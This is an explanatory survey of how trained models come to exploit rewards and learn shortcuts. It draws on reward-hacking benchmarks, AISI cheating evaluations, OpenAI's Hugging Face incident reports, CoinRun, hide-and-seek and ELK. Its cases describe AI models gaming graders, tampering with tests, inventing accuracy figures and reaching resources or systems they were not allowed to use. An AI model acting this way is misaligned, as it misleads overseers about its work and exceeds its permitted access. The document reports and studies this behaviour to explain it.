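OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. One reward signal was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion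 with and without the Nerdy instructions. The change was unwanted but small, because the models could already write goblin metaphors and just wrote more of them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for six kinds of exploit, including format tricks and tampering. The models worked in an isolated computer environment on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention cheating. Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the record of each run.

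One task was to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In another case, a model tampered with a speed test, reasoning that changing the number of iterations would be easier than rewriting the slow code.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, and the gap between the two appeared in all four families of tasks. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero's mainly on reinforcement learning, so the gap suggests that reinforcement learning made exploits more common. However, their later training also differed in other ways, and Thaman treats the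 comparison as observational. The comparison is also between finished models, so it can't show which exploits R1-Zero first found during training.

Most of the exploits were fairly close to ordinary work. In about 31% of them, the model skipped required steps or faked their results. In 24%, it took answers from files left near the task, which is somewhere between a format trick and tampering. Simple precautions, such as hiding those files and protecting the checking programs, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely affected how many tasks the models solved.

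Harder versions of the tasks had the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly. On these, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models' rates rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither Claude increase is large enough to be reliable on its own, but no model's rate fell.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which followed the July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a system exploit from an earlier training run. An agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found an unintended way to reach the original and submitted a copy, which earned a reward that reinforced the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the weakness was previously unknown, so no worked example could have demonstrated it. Still, the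 model had presumably read a great deal about computer security, so the general method was probably familiar.

### How typical the striking cases are

People publish exploits because they are surprising or funny. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by the time of *Specification gaming* (2020). The post that introduced the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list shows what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd occurred.

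The copied library is also a selected case. It came to light in a review of millions of attempts, and OpenAI reports that the vast majority of cheating usually involves finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined tests of hacking skill in which rules limit what a model may attack. All the models tried to cheat some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The methods ranged from searching for solutions online to attacking systems outside the test. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, but AISI warns that they may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. The rate of cheating could therefore stay steady while the methods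 become more extreme.

### Exploits found by random variation

Before language models, reinforcement learning agents usually started with random weights and found exploits through largely random trial and error. The best-known case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat was supposed to finish a race but earned points for hitting targets along the way. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI doesn't report how much training this took. The boat could probably learn the exploit gradually, because hitting any target earned points and better-timed circles earned more.

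Some loopholes come from errors in a simulation. Krakovna and colleagues list a simulated robot that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They don't say how many attempts this took, but figures exist for a similar discovery in a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play it in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents' strategies developed as follows.

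| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter |

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Seekers could ride a box only because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The discovery took about 91 billion time steps, at 240 steps per game. Even after that much training, it mostly combined skills the agents already had. Seekers could climb ramps and hiders could move boxes, and both teams used the same network, so each could draw on what the other had learned.

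Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a bug in the video game Qbert by training a network with a method that varies its weights instead of its actions. In each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, played a game with each, and moved the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In one of three runs, the network finished the first level and then jumped around in a way that made the platforms flash and the score climb to nearly a million. But the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games.

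A related method, which uses random alterations to estimate a gradient, did not find the bug in any of three runs. With so few runs, the difference could easily be luck, but there is also a plausible explanation. A method that tests altered networks and keeps the best can jump past a region of worse-performing networks in a single step, whereas a gradient step follows the average slope.

A language model starts with far more knowledge than these agents had, but that knowledge can narrow what it tries. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine small grid puzzles from earlier safety research into text. They tested four large models without further training, then used GRPO to train four smaller ones, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on four of the puzzles.

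One puzzle is a boat race that awards points for passing arrows on the track in the right direction. After training, the smaller models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points, but their hidden score for real progress around the track was close to zero. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training settled on the nearest exploit and never sampled the better policy of completing laps, which they estimate could earn about 50 points.

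That estimate looks too high. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large model that completed laps, scored only 24 points in 50-step episodes. If the training episodes were the same length, laps scored hardly more than the exploit, so training would have favored laps only slightly.

Another puzzle gives clearer evidence that training can get stuck on a nearby behaviour. On a small island, the trained models mistook water for the goal and walked into it. Drowning ended the episode and avoided the one-point penalty for each further step, so it scored better than wandering around. Training reinforced drowning, even though reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. Only one run, with the largest model, learned to reach the goal. In a third puzzle, telling the models to explore delayed their switch to an unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it.

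### Exploits worked out by reasoning

A capable model can find an exploit by reasoning rather than by chance. Within a single attempt, it can inspect its environment, work out what the grader checks and plan a way around it. If the exploit earns reward, training can then make the model do this routinely.

For example, suppose an exploit takes six particular actions in a row, and an agent acting at random chooses each correctly one time in ten. It completes the exploit once in a million attempts. Suppose a reasoning model instead considers a workaround in 5% of its attempts, and in a fifth of those it finds the exploit and carries it out, so its propensity for the exploit is 1%. In the earlier calculation of how rarity slows learning, that reduces the wait from about a million training steps to about 110.

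Rewarding the random agent strengthens six actions that may be useless in any other task, while rewarding the reasoning model can strengthen the decision to look for a workaround, which is useful in many tasks.

Written reasoning offers some evidence that models find exploits this way. Among models whose reasoning was visible, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of runs with an exploit, and the models often described the exploit as a sensible way to save time. But a stated rationale may not be what caused the action, and AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. In those cases, the exploit may already have become a habit, or the model may have reasoned without writing it down.

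In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions that can be used to compare the loopholes a model can find before and after weight updates. They based 32 of the institutions on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 have loopholes planted in realistic settings, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds.

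A language model with 30 billion weights read the rules and wrote plans to score as highly as possible under them. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the results and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that did not update the weights, giving each method the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

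| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but sampling from the original model found nearly 90% as many. On the planted loopholes, reinforcement learning was not the best method. The original model could therefore already find most of the loopholes that reinforcement learning found.

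The updates did have other effects. In an environment about social media engagement, reinforcement learning reached a score about 25 times higher than repeated prompting did. The best version of the model trained on the real regulations also found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on those loopholes directly. This is what one would expect if training had strengthened a general habit of looking for gaps in rules, although picking the best version after the fact inflates the result.

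"Rediscovering" a real loophole may also be less impressive than it sounds. The loopholes were public knowledge, so they could have been in the model's training data. Another language model judged whether each plan matched a known loophole, and it counted one paragraph of travel advice as exploiting nine of ten loopholes in airline ticketing. Writing a plan, even a drastic one, is also ordinary behaviour for a language model. SocioHack doesn't test whether a model would carry out its plan in a real institution, which would be much further from its usual behaviour.

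### Whether training or the model makes the discovery

On one reading, these cases show that models become able to find remote exploits as they improve. Krakovna and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. OpenAI now reports that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, but that hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. If a model can reason its way to an exploit within one attempt, training doesn't need a gradual path of weight changes to discover it. An earlier model's failure to find a loophole would then be weak evidence that later models won't find it.

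On the other reading, the model worked out the exploit while its weights were fixed, and gradient descent only made that existing behaviour more common. This fits SocioHack's results and the evidence that reward training mostly amplifies what a model already samples. On this view, developers could learn which loopholes training will reach by having the starting model make many attempts.

The second reading describes a single update more accurately, but it is less reassuring over a whole training run. Gradient descent also produced the model's ability to reason about exploits, during pretraining and earlier reinforcement learning, and further updates can change how often the model uses it. In one run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common as training went on. A check of the starting model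 can therefore go out of date before training ends. SocioHack's increase on real regulations, from 54% to 61%, suggests a modest change, but most of its training runs lasted only ten rounds.

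## Shortcut solutions and the bias towards simple rules

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which is one reason to doubt that training will settle on an elaborate exploit. This tendency, called simplicity bias, helps explain why networks large enough to memorise their data often work well on new examples. But it can only protect against loopholes that are more complicated than the intended solution, and many are simpler. A network may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of an incidental feature and fails when that feature disappears.

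### What "simple" means

Researchers use the word in several senses. A rule may be simple because

- it has a short description
- its answer rarely changes when the input changes slightly (low frequency)
- it depends on only a few parts of the input
- a particular network learns it easily

Some also call a rule simple if a large share of weight settings compute it.

A rule can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. For strings of 31 random bits, the majority rule checks whether most of the bits are ones, and the parity rule checks whether the number of ones is odd. Both have short descriptions and depend on all 31 bits. But flipping one bit changes the majority in only about 14% of strings, whereas it always changes the parity. The majority is also much easier to learn, because each bit matches it about 57% of the time and gradient descent can start with any of them, while no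 single bit gives any information about the parity.

Ease of learning also depends on the network, including its starting weights, as the parity results showed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a mathematical version of this idea. In a simplified model of training, the network's error splits into separate patterns, and each shrinks at its own rate:

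remaining error ≈ starting error × e^(−αλt)

Here α is the step size, t is the number of steps, and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. When αt = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts have large λ when they come from a group that dominates the training data.

### Simple rules first, and sometimes only

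Early evidence for simplicity bias came from the order in which networks learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs. They measured how much of a network's success the linear classifier could explain:

explained share = [I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)] / I(F; Y)

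I(F; Y) is the information that the network's predictions F carry about the correct labels Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the part that a linear classifier's predictions L don't already provide. On one image task, L explained 80% of I(F; Y) when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained only 31%. With further training, the network kept what it had learned in the linear phase and added to it.

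In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made imitation photographs that matched real ones only in the average value of each pixel and in how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on the imitations classified real photographs as well as a network trained on real ones. With two more realistic sets of imitations, the two networks performed equally well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Networks pretrained on a larger image collection also learned the simpler statistics first.

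Learning a simple rule first can do harm because networks may not move on to a better one, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. In one dataset, a feature that needed one piece could predict the class 95% of the time, while each of the other features needed six pieces but could predict it perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and made no errors.

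The simple feature got 5% of examples wrong, but the networks fitted at least 98% of their training examples, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. This left little error to push them towards a better rule. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of that answer has size 1 − p. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

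Shah and colleagues found the same neglect in images that paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a 1 with a truck. Four standard network designs used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that gets networks to use the photographs as well, so the neglect can be avoided. It also occurs outside artificial datasets. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textured images relied on a few low-frequency components, even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the answer better.

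### Stars, hospitals and coins

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, but the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their locations. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used that shortcut.

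Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate. If, for example, 80% of one hospital's scans and 10% of another's showed pneumonia, and each supplied half the data, predicting pneumonia for every scan from the first hospital and none from the second would be 85% accurate.

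The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the end wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through all 114 times, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

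The shortcut was easy to prevent. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins everywhere. Many strange rules would also have fitted those training levels, such as moving right except in certain memorised places. Once the data ruled out the shortcut, simplicity bias probably helped the agents learn the intended rule.

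*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggests why a few exceptions can be enough to push a network away from a shortcut in supervised training. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9% on 990 examples that fit the shortcut, and 0.1% on ten that contradict it. By the 1 − p formula, the gradients of the 990 add up to at most 0.99, while those of the ten can reach 9.99, so the exceptions dominate the update. But the network may memorise the exceptions instead of learning a better rule, as Shah's networks apparently did. Langosco and colleagues found a case where a few exceptions were not enough. Their agent learned to go to the top right corner of a maze, where there was always cheese. When they spread the cheese over a larger area around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

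### Shortcuts in large models

Language models can learn equally crude shortcuts. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models with GRPO on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on problems with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%.

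Some models still did the mathematics but chose an option that didn't match their result. One Qwen model with three billion weights wrote working that supported the correct answer but then chose a wrong option, usually A, on 66% of all test questions, according to a language model that judged the answers. A simpler check, which looked for the correct final number in the working, put the figure at 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were close to zero or much lower after training with shuffled options.

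This setup favoured the shortcut in two ways. The models already chose A about a quarter of the time, so the shortcut was easy to sample during training. In the first stage of training, they also had to give a letter without any written working, which made the problems harder to solve. Even so, the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights largely avoided the shortcut. Size can't fully explain this, because the Llama model that collapsed was larger than the 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

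A subtler shortcut links a sentence's grammar to its subject matter. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 to complete facts, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 92% to 94% of facts correctly with the pattern they had seen, but only 40% to 51% with a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy if the pattern stayed the same. Switching to another subject's pattern reduced accuracy most in the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. Shaib and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, but this evidence is less direct because they had not controlled those models' training data.

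Such shortcuts can be hard to notice during training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, point out that examples which encourage shortcuts reduce the training loss efficiently, so training looks normal by the usual measures. Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. In the synthetic arithmetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models skipped steps more often when one number in the question was a strong clue to the answer.

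### Whether the loophole is the simpler rule

These cases support an argument that simplicity bias offers little protection:

1. Among rules that score well, training favours the simpler ones.
2. A loophole is often simpler than the intended solution.
3. So training will often favour the loophole.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) goes further, stating that networks converge to the simplest function consistent with the data, and that this function is the shortcut when the data contain misleading correlations. That is too strong, since "always choose A" is about as simple as a rule can be and the larger Qwen models mostly didn't adopt it. The weaker claim, that networks are biased towards simple rules, works best when the incidental feature is easy for the network to detect and nearly always present in training, like the end of a CoinRun level.

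Simplicity bias explains elaborate exploits less well. To copy a hidden software library, as OpenAI's agent did, a model needs to know a good deal about the surrounding system. If the intended solution is simpler than the exploit, simplicity bias favours the intended solution, at least for a while.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how long. They treat a network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest total description of its data:

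total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how badly the rule predicts them. Consider three rules with invented costs.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.50 |
| Intended solution | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Elaborate exploit | 10,000 | 0 |

The shortcut has the lowest total cost below 2,000 examples, the intended solution has the lowest from there to 180,000, and the exploit has the lowest beyond that. Adding data therefore first helps to remove the crude loophole, the shortcut, but later favors the elaborate one, the exploit.

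Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into low and high. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue, and a watermark was a reliable clue that required memorising many patterns. Across different versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched from colour to the watermark had a correlation of 0.976. Networks needed more data to switch when there were more watermark patterns to memorise.

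The result is impressive but narrower than it looks. The researchers estimated each rule's description length from how much data a network needed to learn that feature by itself. The theory can therefore predict how features compete once their separate difficulties are known, but not which exploits will be easy. It also covers only supervised learning from random starting weights. In reinforcement learning, no amount of data can make an exploit worthwhile until the model samples it.

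An elaborate exploit may also be simpler than it appears if it works on many tasks. The model has to learn how the grader works, but it can then use a single rule, "produce whatever passes", instead of a separate honest method for every kind of problem. Stored answers probably came to dominate in the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues for the same reason. Whether a general understanding of the grader would also dominate depends largely on how much of that understanding the model already has.

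### How pretraining changes what is easy

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether pretraining changes the rule a model prefers. They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two ways. For example, every sentence in one group might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". To find out which feature each model had used, they tested it on sentences that had only one of the two.

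Across 20 such tasks, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature, such as the presence of "the". Only the public RoBERTa used the grammatical feature with any regularity, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. Most of the weaker models could still recognise the grammatical features, since they learned to sort by them when the surface clue was absent. Models therefore needed much less pretraining to detect the grammatical features than to favour them over surface ones.

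Pretraining also reduced the number of exceptions needed to change a model's preference.

| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already partway there with none |

Some critics of the case for AI risk cite this study as evidence that pretraining teaches models to generalise as people intend, so they no longer exploit every ambiguity in a limited set of examples. The trend supports them, although the 30-billion-word result comes from a single model, which was also trained on a wider range of text. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies part of the description of the intended rule, so a model can learn that rule over a shortcut with less data.

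Pretraining also makes exploits easier to learn, because a model that has read about software tests, examiners and security flaws needs to learn much less before it can exploit a grader. Pretraining therefore makes crude shortcuts, such as looking for the word "the", less likely, but it also weakens the protection that came from elaborate exploits being hard to learn. Warstadt's experiment can't show which effect is larger, because the grammatical and surface rules scored the same in training and no third rule scored higher.

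### An exploit of the objective or a gap in the data

Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, and give the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two. The CoinRun reward was correct, and an agent that ran past a misplaced coin scored badly on it, whereas a program that pauses Tetris still scores well because the reward itself is wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that failures like the one in CoinRun are better described as learning a shortcut goal than a shortcut behaviour, since the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

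A loophole can earn the same reward as the intended solution, or more. In CoinRun, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward during training, so which one the network learned depended on its biases. If a grader accepts empty answers more often than honest attempts, training favours empty answers, and a bias towards honest work would have to overcome that pressure.

More varied training data can remove a shortcut that comes from a gap in the data. In CoinRun, for example, the shortcut starts to lose reward as soon as the coin moves. But adding problems marked by the same faulty grader only creates more chances to reward the exploit. Unusual test cases expose a shortcut like CoinRun's if they are scored correctly, whereas a faulty grader may keep giving an exploit high marks on every test.

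Closing a loophole late in training may not fully undo its effects. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 more training steps with the answer options shuffled. Some recovered, but two runs of a three-billion-weight Llama model still chose A on 76% and 72% of 50 questions from other subjects. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) average a model's predictions over edited versions of each input in which the shortcut feature varies, without changing the model's weights. This performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, but someone has to identify the shortcut first.

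A gap in one model's training data can also become a flaw in another model's objective. Developers often train a reward model on examples of good and bad answers, then use its scores as the reward for a language model. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how reward models can learn to favour long, neatly formatted or confident answers because those features went with quality in their training examples. In the reward model, this is an ordinary shortcut that better examples might have prevented. But the language model's objective now actually rewards length and confidence, so more training on it can make the problem worse.

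## Random labels and annotation errors

Training can also produce a network that memorizes the answer to each training example instead of learning any rule, even a shortcut. People make many mistakes when they label real data, and whether a network fits those mistakes or corrects them depends largely on how long it trains and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Labels with nothing to learn

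In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A picture of a frog might be labeled a truck, and the labels stayed the same throughout training. A network with 1.65 million weights learned all of them.

| Training labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
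|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The researchers did not adjust any settings for the random labels, and training took only a few times longer than usual. A larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Standard techniques against memorisation did not reliably prevent this. The larger network still learned about 90% of its labels with them, although an older design, AlexNet, failed to learn random labels once the researchers penalised large weights.

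Simplicity bias doesn't set a hard limit on what training can reach. A random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to record, so random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs take about 166,000 bits, and almost certainly no rule describes them in far fewer. Gradient descent still found weights that reproduce these labels.

The random labels left no sensible rule to find, so the experiment does not show that training prefers such solutions. With correct labels, the same network classified 86% of new photographs correctly, which it could not have done from stored answers alone. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though it is not confined to simple models. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even networks trained on random labels don't just store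 the answers. They also pick up properties of the pictures, which can help or hinder later training on real labels.

Unlike parity, a list of answers is easy to learn gradually, because each label the network learns lowers the loss whether or not it has learned the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training can reach every remote loophole.

### Why correct labels come first

Real datasets contain both correct and wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

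The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that the gradients of examples that share a pattern add up, while those of noisy examples tend to cancel. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and 50 of 1,000 cat photographs are labelled "dog". At first the network gives both labels a probability of 0.5. By the 1 − p formula, each correctly labelled photograph pushes the features that cats share towards "cat" with a strength of 0.5, and each mislabelled one pushes them towards "dog" with the same strength. The net push on these shared features is 450 towards "cat", while a feature that appears in only one photograph gets a push of 0.5.

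As the network becomes more confident, each correct label contributes a smaller gradient at the "cat" logit, and each wrong label contributes a larger one in the opposite direction. The two groups balance when the probability of "cat" reaches 95%, because 950 × 0.05 and 50 × 0.95 are both 47.5. After that, the shared features can't reduce the loss any further. The network can still reduce it by learning to recognise the 50 mislabelled photographs individually, and each of them now contributes a gradient of size 0.95 towards learning its distinctive features.

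Early stopping ends training near this point, before the network has memorised much. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little or no loss of accuracy on real data.

### What an error costs an honest model

A network that says "95% cat" for every cat photograph is honest about how reliable the labels are, but it pays for the wrong ones. Its average loss is

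−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one. If the errors are random, no model can do better on photographs it hasn't seen before. Memorising removes the cost on the training photographs, but it doesn't help with the next one.

Suppose instead that the annotator systematically labels cats on leads as dogs, and that 5% of the cats are on leads. A network that learns this exception incurs no loss from it, either on the training photographs or on new ones labelled the same way. It scores better than a network that correctly identifies every cat, so it has found a loophole in the objective.

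Whether the exception is worth learning depends on how complicated it is. In the description-length picture of Marty and colleagues, learning it shortens the description of the data by 0.20 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per example. An exception that took 10,000 extra bits to describe would therefore reduce the total length only after about 35,000 examples. The rule about leads would do so after far fewer.

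A model can also reduce the loss from label errors without copying any of them. Suppose all the errors fall among the hardest tenth of the photographs, where half the labels are wrong. A model that recognises hard photographs and gives both answers equal probability there has an average loss of only 0.07 nats across the full set. It has learned useful information about where the annotator is unreliable.

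### Predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes what could happen if training rewarded a model for predicting human judgements. In its story, an AI guards a diamond by choosing actions that make camera footage look good, and some of those actions work by tampering with the camera. The AI predicts the footage accurately, so its internal calculations probably reflect the tampering. The developers want to train a "reporter" that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

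They train it on cases that people have labelled. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. If someone tampers with the camera in a way no person would notice, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

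Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favours the simulator, because the simulator copies it. The size of this advantage depends on the error rate. Over a million examples with a 5% error rate, a perfect simulator gains about 286,000 bits over an honest, calibrated reporter. With a single mistake in a million examples, it gains about 21 bits. A modest bias towards honest answers could outweigh 21 bits but probably not 286,000.

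Christiano and colleagues similarly argue, without giving numbers, that if training had a bias towards the honest reporter on perfect data, it would still have that bias with a small amount of error. Developers could reduce the errors that matter by penalising only answers that people confidently judge to be worse than an alternative, by using another AI to point out possible mistakes, or by rechecking the few examples with the most influence on the result. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about the case with no errors, where the two reporters earn the same score and only the biases of training determine which one results.

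Training may be able to find the simulator even though the simulator has to model human judgement, which seems complicated. An AI that predicts a world with people in it may already contain such a model, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the reporter could reuse it.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

OpenAI researchers tested a version of this problem with a small model in the role of the human judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as

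gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. The worrying exception was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. On that task, the students recovered only about 10%.

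The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that always answered correctly would agree with it on 70% of examples. A student that agreed with it on 80% must have copied at least a third of its errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, although larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

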